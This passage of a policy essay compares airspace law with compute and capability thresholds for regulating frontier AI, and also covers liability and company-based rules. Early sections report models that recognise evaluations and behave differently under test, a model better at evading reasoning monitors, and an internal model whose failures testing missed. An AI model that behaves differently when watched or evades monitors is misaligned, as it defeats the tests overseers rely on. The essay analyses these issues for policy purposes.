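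When tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can act as if it had. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6: it decided that the model was below the threshold for automated research, but still published the kind of report on sabotage that crossing the threshold would have required. Like a rebuttable presumption, this approach will subject some models to precautions they don't need. That burden is small when the precaution is a written report, but would be much larger if it were a ban on release.

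### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better, or perform worse, when it detects that it is being evaluated. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and told readers to weigh the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Two months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of such awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

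Recognizing a test affects some results more than others. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into networks, even if it recognized the test. Failing to break in, or declining a chance to sabotage its monitors, is weaker evidence if the model may have known it was being watched. Recognition therefore most undermines thresholds that depend on a model's willingness to deceive, such as Anthropic's sabotage threshold.

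More realistic tests help. OpenAI has developed a method that uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how a model will behave after launch. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and found that models were less likely to recognise that they were being evaluated. The method's median error was a factor of 1.5, so if it predicted a fault in 20 of every 100,000 replies, the true figure would typically be between 13 and 30. The method is useful for finding faults that occur in ordinary use, but a rare decision to commit sabotage might never appear in the sample. Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of this kind, so developers cannot count on this check continuing to work.

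### Who sets and marks the test

The company that stands to profit from a model often designs the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They may judge honestly, but a legislator would not normally let a factory certify its own emissions without inspection.

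In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it. This criticism applies to thresholds in general, because accurate tests will not help if the danger begins well below the level the developer chose.

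Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the reviewers, can demand a review of any other risk report, though that review may be private. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report and publish their findings unless the review is private. They cannot stop a release. It is unclear whether the November announcement makes a review automatic, because the policy refers to a model that has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic based its announcement on future models.

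*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Evaluators inside the company could see whether staff had tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, which a reader of the final report cannot. But an evaluator who depends on the company's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a legal right of access would remove some of that pressure.

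### Models that stay inside the company

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that OpenAI gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access. OpenAI says it then built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. If OpenAI had tested the model only before selling it, staff would have used it without those protections until then.

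Duties that begin at release do not cover a model's internal use before then. The EU's AI Act regulates models that companies put on the market. Its recitals exclude purely internal use if it is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. California requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model when they deploy it. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state.

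Company frameworks have started to cover internal models too. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. Staff may therefore use the model for a month or more before outsiders learn of the risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies earlier, requiring a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, conducted by an outside evaluator for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

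The question became more pressing on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Withholding a model keeps it from people who want to make weapons, but its developer can still use it in internal research, where the main worries are sabotage and runaway acceleration. A law that applies only after release would not cover an unreleased model.

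## Company-based triggers, scheduled updates and liability

A law could cover unreleased models by placing its duties on the companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for this approach. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would also consider counting only compute spending.

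### Why start with the company?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered everything the company built, including o1-mini.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a powerful agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot, and the two could be dangerous together. For much the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies.

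A law about models also has to define when a model is new, which is hard when developers keep adjusting and combining existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new ability it has found in any of its models. Nobody would then need to decide whether the compute from a failed training run counts, or whether a cheap model is covered because an expensive model designed it.

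They compare AI developers to banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so American law supervises the bank itself, and supervises large banks more strictly. It regulates drugs one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

A developer with a budget of $1.5 billion could try to evade a company-based test by setting up two subsidiaries that each spend $750 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They also think evasion would be obvious, because only five to ten American firms develop frontier models. Their reply is persuasive for deliberate splitting, but even an honest company could find it hard to measure its AI spending. If it also sells phones and advertising, it would have to decide how much of a shared data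 centre counts as AI research.

### A dangerous small firm and a harmless large one

The sample statute would not cover a firm with 30 employees that spends $20 million on a protein model that can design toxins. It would not cover the firm even if it spent $2 billion, because the statute's definition of AI research is limited to models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

Suppose a supermarket chain with $100 billion in revenue spends $2 billion on software that forecasts demand for milk. A test based on revenue alone would cover the chain, but the sample statute would not, for the same reason that it doesn't cover the protein firm. The statute would cover a telephone company that spent $1.2 billion on mediocre chatbots. That company would have to write reports about models that pose no threat, which is wasteful, though it could afford to.

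*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested after the veto, advised against general tests of company size. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could count as small by measures such as number of employees, while huge companies in other industries might be covered merely for experimenting with AI. This objection applies mainly to tests of head count or total revenue, and a test of AI spending avoids it. The revenue test that California later adopted in SB 53 is more open to the objection, because a start-up that spent $2 billion of its investors' money before selling anything would escape the law's duties for large developers.

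Their other example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a problem for any test based on company size. At the chip prices used earlier for the EU's threshold, training DeepSeek-V3 would cost roughly $15 million. Experiments and salaries add to that, but a firm could plausibly build an influential model for much less than $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and say they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure and would still regulate the largest developers because the most capable models may have dangers of their own, such as skilled deception. That is a good reason for a company-based rule, but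 the rule would still not cover the protein firm.

### What $100 million buys

Money is a familiar measure, but the amount of computing it buys keeps changing, so the models covered by a cost threshold can change too. This matters for bills like SB 1047. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations or if developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test and required a model to exceed both the computing and cost thresholds to be covered.

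The cost test made no difference at first, because 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million. But analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the price of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would drop below $100 million after about 16 months. By 2029, the bill's real threshold would have been about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the amount a developer could use before spending $100 million, rather than the usually quoted 10²⁶.

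As training became cheaper, the cost test would have kept smaller companies out of the law, and its supporters could say that this was its purpose. However, a model is no safer because its developer paid less for chips. By replacing the original performance test with the cost test, legislators gave up protection against missing cheap but capable models in order to avoid covering too many cheap ones.

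Under the bill, the developer would have calculated the cost itself from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could manipulate such figures if the rules let them leave out repeated computations, abandoned lines of work or everything except the final training run.

Falling prices affect a company-based test too. If compute becomes five times cheaper, as in the projection, a company can buy as much of it for $900 million in 2029 as it could for $4.5 billion in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending figure to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Which companies lead may change slowly, but a company well below the threshold could still match what the leaders were doing five years earlier.

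### Who changes the number

Somebody will have to revise the threshold, whether it is set in dollars or computing operations. The main designs differ in who revises it and how much warning developers get.

| Design | Who decides | How fast the figure can change | What developers know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in a statute | The legislature | Only when it passes a new law | The figure, until then |
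| Amended by an agency | Officials, within the powers the statute gives them | Usually months or years in the US | That a change is coming, from the public consultation |
| Indexed to the largest training run | Officials applying a formula | As often as the formula says, such as every three months | The formula, but not the next figure |
| Reviewed on a schedule | The legislature or an agency, after a review | Once a year, if the decision-maker acts on each review | The date of the review, but not its result |

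SB 1047 combined two of these. The state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027 and, according to the legislative database LegiPlex, would have had to update its regulations every year. Only a new statute could have changed the $100 million threshold.

An American federal agency usually has to publish a proposed change, invite comments, answer them, publish the final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an Institute for Law & AI paper, reports that the steps up to the final rule take from several months to several years. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several more months. Over a two-year process, the compute used by the largest models could grow 25-fold.

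Congress can shorten the process, for example by letting an agency put a new threshold into effect first and take comments afterwards. This would help when a new training method suddenly makes small models dangerous, but a developer could become covered halfway through a training run it had planned under the old rule.

Courts can also slow an agency down. In 2010 the US Department of Energy decided that a statute about "small electric motors" applied to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. They lost because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The US Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, so a judge would now decide what "small" means, and could also decide what "frontier" means. Congress can avoid much of this risk by expressly authorising an agency to define the term. An agency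 with power only to change a compute figure still could not switch to a different measure.

In the 1990s the US restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of operations they could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to be able to replace a measure as well as change its value.

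Indexing a threshold avoids repeated arguments over the figure, but the legislature still has to choose the index. Kumar and Manning's threshold, a tenth of the largest training run, rises as developers train larger models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses an index of "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency would then correspond to fewer actual operations as methods improved.

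The effective-compute index does more to keep dangerous abilities covered, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. Methods may improve faster for coding than for biology, so the result depends on which tests officials choose. The index also isn't adjusted for better defences, which might make an old ability less dangerous.

Another kind of index uses performance directly. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They admit that this definition depends on the pace of progress. If scores hardly rose for a year, very few systems would qualify, and a sudden jump could bring in many.

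The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law keeps that decision with elected legislators, who have no deadline for acting on the department's advice.

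A fixed review date is still useful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a survey in which American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when a law required reviews at set intervals. All of them said such reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time.

None of the compute thresholds in the European and American laws appears to have changed since taking effect. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the European Commission would brief EU countries that September on plans to update its threshold, but the 2026 amendments did not change it. California's first review is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The revoked executive order had required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. The European case is the most informative because the Commission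 could have updated its threshold without a new statute. A faster procedure doesn't help much if officials cannot agree on the new figure or don't want to.

### Making developers pay for harm

A liability rule depends less on sorting models in advance, because nobody has a reason to sue over a harmless model. American developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care, and a victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed in that duty and that the failure caused the harm. SB 1047 would have written such a duty into statute for the models it covered and let the Attorney General sue for damages. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 1047's successor, SB 53, does not make developers liable for harm their models cause.

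Some scholars want to go further and impose strict liability, as British law does for damage on the ground from aircraft. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A victim would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Otherwise, if nobody knew how to make a model safe, a court could find that the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, even though it would have been wiser not to release the model.

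One objection to liability is that no company could pay for the worst disasters. A start-up with $20 million has little more to fear from a $10 billion lawsuit than from a $20 million one. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, and would let courts award extra damages when a smaller accident reveals a much larger danger. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage in a way that had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected loss from the larger disaster was $1 billion, and a court could increase the award by up to that amount.

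This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that they could never pay for. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of such a disaster with no past ones to go on, and lowering the estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would cut the extra award from $1 billion to $10 million. Insurers would have the same difficulty estimating the risk. Some already want to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly.

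Under strict liability, courts would also have to decide who caused the harm. The owner of a barn hit by a wheel from an aircraft knows whom to sue, but if someone uses three chatbots, a textbook and a modified open model to make a poison, each developer can say that the poisoner would have managed without its help. One answer is joint liability, which lets the victim recover full damages from any responsible company. This helps when several companies contributed and some cannot pay, but the victim would still have to show that each model had contributed.

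Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict and joint liability for systems that combine high ability, generality and autonomy. Developers would face only ordinary fault-based liability if they kept a model below a compute threshold or showed that it was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe. A small dangerous model could again escape the stricter rule, but its victims could still sue for negligence.

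In such a case, a court might treat training compute as evidence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that heavy use of compute could help show that a developer should have foreseen serious harm, and that a company's public safety promises could affect how much care it is legally required to take. A judge would need to be careful with this evidence, since the protein firm's low compute is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is.

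Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. The prospect of paying compensation may deter a developer beforehand, but it does not help a regulator learn which models exist, and compensation cannot undo an epidemic. Liability therefore works better alongside reporting duties than as a replacement for them.

### Protection from suit

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead offer developers protection from liability in return for meeting safety duties. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that these harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and more than $1 billion in property damage, even when the model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

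To qualify, a developer would have to meet requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The whole Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

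OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, because developers would still be liable for reckless and intentional harm, and for any harm too small to count as critical. Oddly, the second exception would let 20 people injured by a developer's carelessness sue, but not 200 people seriously injured by the same carelessness.

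This kind of protection gives companies more reason to pay for precautions than they would have if one lawsuit might cost them everything whatever they did. Clear duties would also spare juries from deciding how a company should have tested a new kind of model. But a legislature has to list those duties before anyone knows which precautions matter most. A developer that had met the listed duties could then carelessly skip an obvious further test and keep its protection, as long as it wasn't reckless.

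The bill would also reverse the usual incentive to stay below a threshold. It protects only developers of models that took a great deal of compute or money to train, so a smaller developer could be sued for negligence over a disaster for which a larger one would be immune. A company just below the threshold might well train its model longer to gain that immunity.

A legislature could stop short of immunity and let courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it met its safety duties. Victims could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the company never ran a test its own engineers had requested. The presumption could also cover small developers that chose to meet the same duties, so the legislature would not need a compute threshold to decide who qualified.

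## The comparison tested premise by premise

Put as an argument, the comparison between airspace and AI runs like this:

1. Aircraft made an unlimited legal claim, that a landowner owns everything up to the sky, absurd.
2. Courts and legislatures drew a boundary that kept the useful part of the claim and dropped the rest.
3. The boundary worked because it used a quantity, height, that tracks what landowners care about.
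4. Training compute, or measured capability, tracks the danger of an AI system in the same way.
5. So a threshold in compute or capability can keep AI regulation within sensible limits, as a height did for the landowner's claim.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Abramowicz and Duffy discuss aeroplanes and AI in the same article, but their comparison is about how courts should apply old law. Extending it to compute thresholds is an inference they don't make. A 2003 paper, *Revolutionary Ideas for Radio Regulation*, uses airspace to argue about how far a regulator's authority should extend. It points out that American aviation rules are only advisory on tall buildings, although tall buildings matter a great deal to pilots. It argues that a federal law covering every use of the sky would raise serious constitutional problems, yet federal radio law is a law of that type.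 This argument is about which activities a regulator should control and doesn't depend on a numerical threshold.

### Was the claim ever unlimited?

In 2005 the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote that a single sentence in *Causby* had ended hundreds of years of property law and left the world much wealthier. Claeys, in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine*, calls such accounts the "ad coelum fable". He accepts that landowners, airlines and lawyers were unsure for a time how courts would treat overflights, but he argues that property law could already deal with them before Justice Douglas wrote the *Causby* opinion.

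On his account, many judges had always treated the ad coelum maxim as shorthand for a purpose, letting people make good use of their land. In *Galbraith v. Oliver*, an 1867 Pennsylvania case, people living near a coal-fired flour mill sued over its pollution. The judge quoted the maxim as the theory, but said that in practice a man could insist only on as much of the surrounding air as he needed for his health, his comfort and the safety of his property. Judges also made separate rules for oil and gas, which flow from one plot to the next, although the maxim taken literally would have given them to whoever owned the surface.

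Claeys thinks even unlimited airspace ownership made sense before aircraft. Giving each owner the whole column of air shared out sunlight and room for chimney smoke among owners in proportion to their land, and it got in nobody's way because others had little use for the air at 5,000 feet. Once aircraft gave the high air another use, judges applied the old purpose to the new facts and reached a different answer.

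His evidence supports his account of the later history better than the earlier history. He relies mainly on judicial opinions from the 1930s, choosing those he finds best reasoned and reading them in support of his own theory that property rests on productive labour. *Galbraith* is one trial court's decision. The English judges who found a trespass when a horse put its head over a boundary did not consider what anyone needed the air for.

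Abramowicz and Duffy reach a similar result by reading Blackstone closely, and they find three ambiguities. He leaves open whether a landowner owns the air outright and how high the sky is. As late as 1912, a magazine described 612-foot skyscrapers as reaching "into the sky". Blackstone also does not say that a property right always includes a right to keep people out. He allowed hunters to chase badgers and foxes across other people's land because killing such animals was "said to be profitable to the public".

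The hunting exception is the most useful to a pilot. Virginia still lets fox hunters follow their dogs across private land. A judge in 1910 could have reasoned that an air route benefited the public at least as much as a fox hunt, and so allowed the aircraft to pass without rejecting anything Blackstone wrote.

A century earlier, in *Pickering v Rudd* (1815), the case about the barber's signboard, the English judge Lord Ellenborough had said he did not think it a trespass to interfere with the column of air over someone's land. That view would in effect have let balloons fly over private land. Abramovitch explains that it is weak authority because the remark went beyond what the case required, the lawyers had cited no earlier decisions, and he sounds much less certain in one of the two published reports than in the other.

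Other English judges shared his doubts. In 1845 one called the maxim "a mere presumption", and in 1870 another said it often did not hold, particularly for property in towns. Germany went further in its Civil Code of 1896, seven years before the Wright brothers flew. The Code gives the landowner the space above the land, but does not let him forbid interference at a height where he has no interest in preventing it. Balloonists had been flying since 1783, and apparently nobody ever sued one merely for passing overhead, according to a Mises Daily review of Stuart Banner's history of airspace law.

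The opening premise therefore needs weakening. Lawyers had long partly understood that the maxim claimed more airspace than anyone needed, and people had not been enforcing it to its full height. Aircraft made it urgent to say so. Judges could trim the claim back to a purpose it already had, which was the use of land. In AI, a law broad enough to cover a shopkeeper's spreadsheet is something drafters worry about, not a rule they inherited, and there are no centuries of cases showing what such a law is for. Drafters have to settle its purpose before they can tell whether a threshold fits it.

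### A standard with numbers attached

It is easier to accept that the boundary kept the useful part of landowners' claim to the air above them. Landowners can still build, plant trees and object to a neighbour's crane, while airlines can fly across a continent without asking permission from anyone below. People who live beside runways have done less well, but many have been able to claim compensation. It is doubtful, though, that a numerical height limit produced this result.

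Neither the German Code nor the Swiss Code, which adopted a similar rule in 1907, gives a height in feet or metres. British law requires a "reasonable" height. *Causby* gave American landowners the immediate reaches of the air, which courts have still not defined, as the Federalist Society's *Developments on Drones, Air Rights, and Takings* points out. Aviation went from propellers to wide-body jets without a precise property line, so it evidently did not need one. In *Swetland*, a judge did make 500 feet an enforceable line, but the appeal court replaced it with a standard two years later.

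Numbers were still useful because pilots needed to know how low they could fly and Congress needed to mark the bottom of the public highway. Later courts avoided much argument by presuming that flights above 500 feet took nothing from the landowner. Claeys describes the standard as the landowner's "effective possession", meaning the air an owner could realistically occupy and control. He writes that many different ceilings could have put that standard into practice, much as many different speed limits could promote safe driving.

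That is true for airliners but not for drones, as the dispute over the 200-foot line showed. *Clearing the Air*, a law-firm article on that dispute, welcomed the end of the proposed line. It favored asking instead what substantial interference means for a small drone, and whether a drone interferes differently from an ordinary aircraft. Those questions are reasonable, but someone would have to answer them in each case, which the line was proposed to avoid.

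Airspace law mostly had a standard first and added numbers to make it easier to apply. Europe's presumption about large AI models has the same structure, since 10²⁵ FLOP stands in for a test of high-impact capabilities and a provider can appeal to that test. The lower tier of California's law has no such test behind its 10²⁶ figure. If a new training method made that figure a bad guide, developers and officials would have no underlying standard to turn to for a better answer. The history of airspace supports Europe's arrangement much more than California's.

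### Height compared with compute

Height is a good measure of interference partly because of physics. In open air, the intensity of the sound from a small source falls with the square of the distance:

intensity at the new distance ÷ intensity at the old distance = (old distance ÷ new distance)²

Sound reaching the ground directly below an aircraft at 500 feet is about one twenty-fifth as intense as it would be if the aircraft were at 100 feet, a drop of 14 decibels. The wind from its propellers and the glare of its lights also weaken with height. The landowner's needs change very slowly. A farmhouse and the trees around it need about as much airspace now as they did in 1926.

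Height is only a proxy for disturbance. Curtin's drone at 50 metres disturbed nobody at the Wyton kennels, whereas a four-engined bomber at that height would have woken the Causbys. The 500-foot figure also depended on the aircraft of its day. According to *Revolutionary Ideas for Radio Regulation*, officials based it on technical analysis of machines such as a 90-horsepower biplane and a 220-horsepower monoplane, and courts have continued to give that early judgment weight. This gives defenders of compute thresholds some support, because the figure outlasted the engineering behind it.

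The height limit survived for reasons that don't apply well to AI thresholds. Most flights moved much higher, far above any plausible limit, and an owner who suffered under louder aircraft could still prove actual harm. The unit of measurement also stayed the same, whereas a given number of training operations produces a more capable model each year as methods improve.

If aircraft had behaved like that, the noise from a plane at any given height would have tripled every year. To keep the ground equally quiet, a legislature would have had to multiply its minimum height by the square root of three, or about 1.73, each year. A 500-foot limit would have become 866 feet after one year, 1,500 after two and about 2,600 after three. Landowners would soon have stopped seeing 500 feet as protection. Barnett thinks regulating AI by compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip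 became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Developers can also get a very capable model while staying below a compute threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to do this. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model it already has, or let a finished model use more compute on each answer. A pilot flying 80 feet above a barn has no similar way to count as being at 600 feet, short of lying about his height.

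Compute and height share one weakness, since neither measures how often something happens. Bommasani and colleagues object that training compute leaves out how companies distribute a model and how people adopt it, so a model that never leaves the laboratory has the same training compute as an identical one with a billion users. Height also leaves out the number of flights. The Supreme Court dealt with that in *Causby* by requiring flights to be both low and frequent before they counted as a taking.

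The best defence of compute is more modest than the premise requires. In its comments on the draft California report, the Institute for Law & AI argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk in question. It thought compute met those conditions best, though imperfectly, and preferred compute combined with other measures to a test based on the developer. It also accepted that any threshold will become obsolete, so it wanted one that officials could update quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler likewise called compute the most suitable measure only "currently".

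Other researchers disagree even with that. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) urges NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, to help settle such questions. It sorts the literature into people who favour compute thresholds if lawmakers design them well, people who reject them as poor proxies, and people who would use compute only alongside closer measures of risk. It suggests that a threshold combining compute with test results might work better than either alone.

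The argument from airspace works only if the quantity being limited keeps roughly the same relation to the protected interest for decades, so it isn't enough for compute to be a good first filter for this year's models, even if it is one.

### Are capability tests closer to the ordinary-use test?

Capability thresholds resemble the ordinary-use test in some ways. A judge applying that test asks what the air is for, and an evaluator asks what a model can do. Both questions are closer to the law's purpose than a count of feet or operations, and both can be applied to unfamiliar machines, but the answers tend to be late and disputed. In *MBR Acres*, the High Court asked whether a drone had flown at a height that *could* interfere with ordinary use, which is much like asking whether a model *could* help with a weapon.

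But the judge starts from the land, looking at the bungalow, the trees and the washing line to work out how much air they need, while an evaluator starts from the model. That is closer to measuring how much noise an aircraft can make at full power before anyone knows where it will fly. To copy the ordinary-use test more faithfully, a regulator would also have to study the people and systems that a model might harm. For example, a model that can break into hospital computers through a particular flaw becomes less dangerous once the hospitals fix that flaw, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

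Judges in airspace cases can also draw on ordinary experience, since it takes no expertise to see that a family uses the air around its chimney. A capability threshold may depend on how much an AI model would help a would-be poisoner, and very few people know how much help such a person needs or how to tell significant help from a little. The developers who set these thresholds have struggled to define that difference in advance.

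Some American courts apply the ordinary-use test by asking whether a flight did real harm, and capability tests don't resemble that version. The closest match to it in AI regulation, apart from a lawsuit, is probably data on how people use a model after its release. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* gives such data as an example of a measure that can reflect risk well but may be hard to get. The data would also come only after people had begun using the model, much as a trespass case begins after the flight.

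Capability tests therefore fit the comparison better than compute does, but they share the ordinary-use test's uncertainty. The fixed height that worked for aircraft is the wrong precedent for a capability threshold.

### Who controls the other side of the line?

The airspace boundary limited a private right to exclude people, while a compute threshold limits a public power to regulate them. Because of this difference, the conclusion would not follow even if compute were a perfect proxy for danger.

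By the late 1920s an American pilot at 2,000 feet was beyond the landowner's control but still had to obey the aviation authorities, whose rules applied at every height. In practice the law had moved control of the upper air from a very large number of private owners to a few public bodies. Courts could limit landowners' claims with little worry because those bodies regulated the airspace. A developer that stays below a compute threshold, by contrast, escapes the specialised public rules themselves. General law still applies, so a victim can sue for negligence and a prosecutor can charge fraud, but perhaps no agency knows that the model exists.

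The holder of a private right also has a reason to enforce it. If a height limit let aircraft fly too low, a farmer whose chickens died would notice and sue. If a limit was too strict, a builder could pay the neighbours for permission. Few people can tell when a compute threshold is too high. Those who might later be harmed by an unexamined model don't know who they are, and they hold no right that a developer could pay them to waive.

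Supporters of the comparison could answer that the two boundaries solve the same practical problem. The developer of a small model would resemble the pilot, and the regulator would resemble the landowner whose consent the pilot would otherwise need. This fairly describes the burden of over-broad rules, because a law that made thousands of harmless developers apply for permission would obstruct them much as private ownership of airspace would obstruct pilots.

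The comparison leaves out the harm done by rules that are too narrow. Claeys thinks creating a commons at high altitude had no real downsides, but he warns that there might be some in other regulatory disputes. He adds that people who retell the airspace story tend to count the harm from too much control and forget the harm from too little. He had eminent domain and the copyright dispute over Google Books in mind, but the warning applies at least as well to AI.

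### Climbing and cutting compute

The two thresholds also work in opposite directions, since a pilot gains freedom by going above a certain height, whereas a developer takes on duties by going above a certain amount of compute. The difference would be trivial if it were only a matter of labels, because if the law measured closeness to the ground instead of height, more of the measured quantity would bring more legal trouble in both cases.

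How people avoid the threshold matters much more. A pilot who climbs from 400 feet to 600 to avoid a claim delivers less than half the sound intensity to the garden below, so the landowner gets the reduction in noise that the rule was meant to provide. A developer who plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might find better data and finish with 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold. The model may be as capable as the one first planned, and in that case the public gains nothing except perhaps lower electricity use.

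Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute costs money, so developers have a reason to use less of it whether or not anyone regulates them. Airlines, by contrast, have a commercial reason to fly far above houses, because airliners burn less fuel in thin air. But the leading AI companies also want the most capable models they can build, and they keep spending more on their largest training runs. The companies just behind them are the ones that can fall below a threshold simply by becoming more efficient.

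### Harm beneath the flight path and harm anywhere

A low-flying aircraft disturbs the people underneath it. They know when it happens, they can usually find out who did it, and the disturbance ends when the aircraft leaves. If a legislature sets the height badly, the people who suffer live in a few predictable places, and a court can work out what they have lost, which for the Causbys was $2,000. By contrast, someone can use a model below a compute threshold in one country to attack a hospital in another, even if the developer and the hospital have never heard of each other.

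This bears on why it was fair to take the upper air from landowners, which Claeys explains through the 1930 Massachusetts case about the country estate. Even if high flights took a little property from landowners, the same people gained as travellers and as buyers of goods that came by air. American constitutional lawyers call this an average reciprocity of advantage, meaning that a rule's benefits compensate most of the people it burdens. The court saw that this reasoning was much weaker for flights 100 feet above the trees, where a few people lost a lot.

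Cheap, lightly regulated AI models may offer most people a similar exchange, in which they get useful software and never encounter a dangerous version of it. But cheap software would not compensate the victims of an attack that a small model made possible.

The property scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith have raised a related objection to Claeys's account, which is that when air travel was new, nobody could be sure it would benefit everyone. Claeys replies that officials always have to act on probabilities, and that waiting for certainty would have been impractical. That is a good answer when the worst result of a mistake is noise on a farm and a compensation payment, but it is less reassuring when a mistake could kill thousands of people.

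Aircraft can also kill people on the ground, and of the dangers they pose, this one most resembles the danger from AI. Lawmakers never relied on the landowner's property boundary to prevent it. They used safety rules that applied at every height and, in Britain and many American states, made aircraft owners pay for the damage regardless of fault.

### Should courts leave new technology alone?

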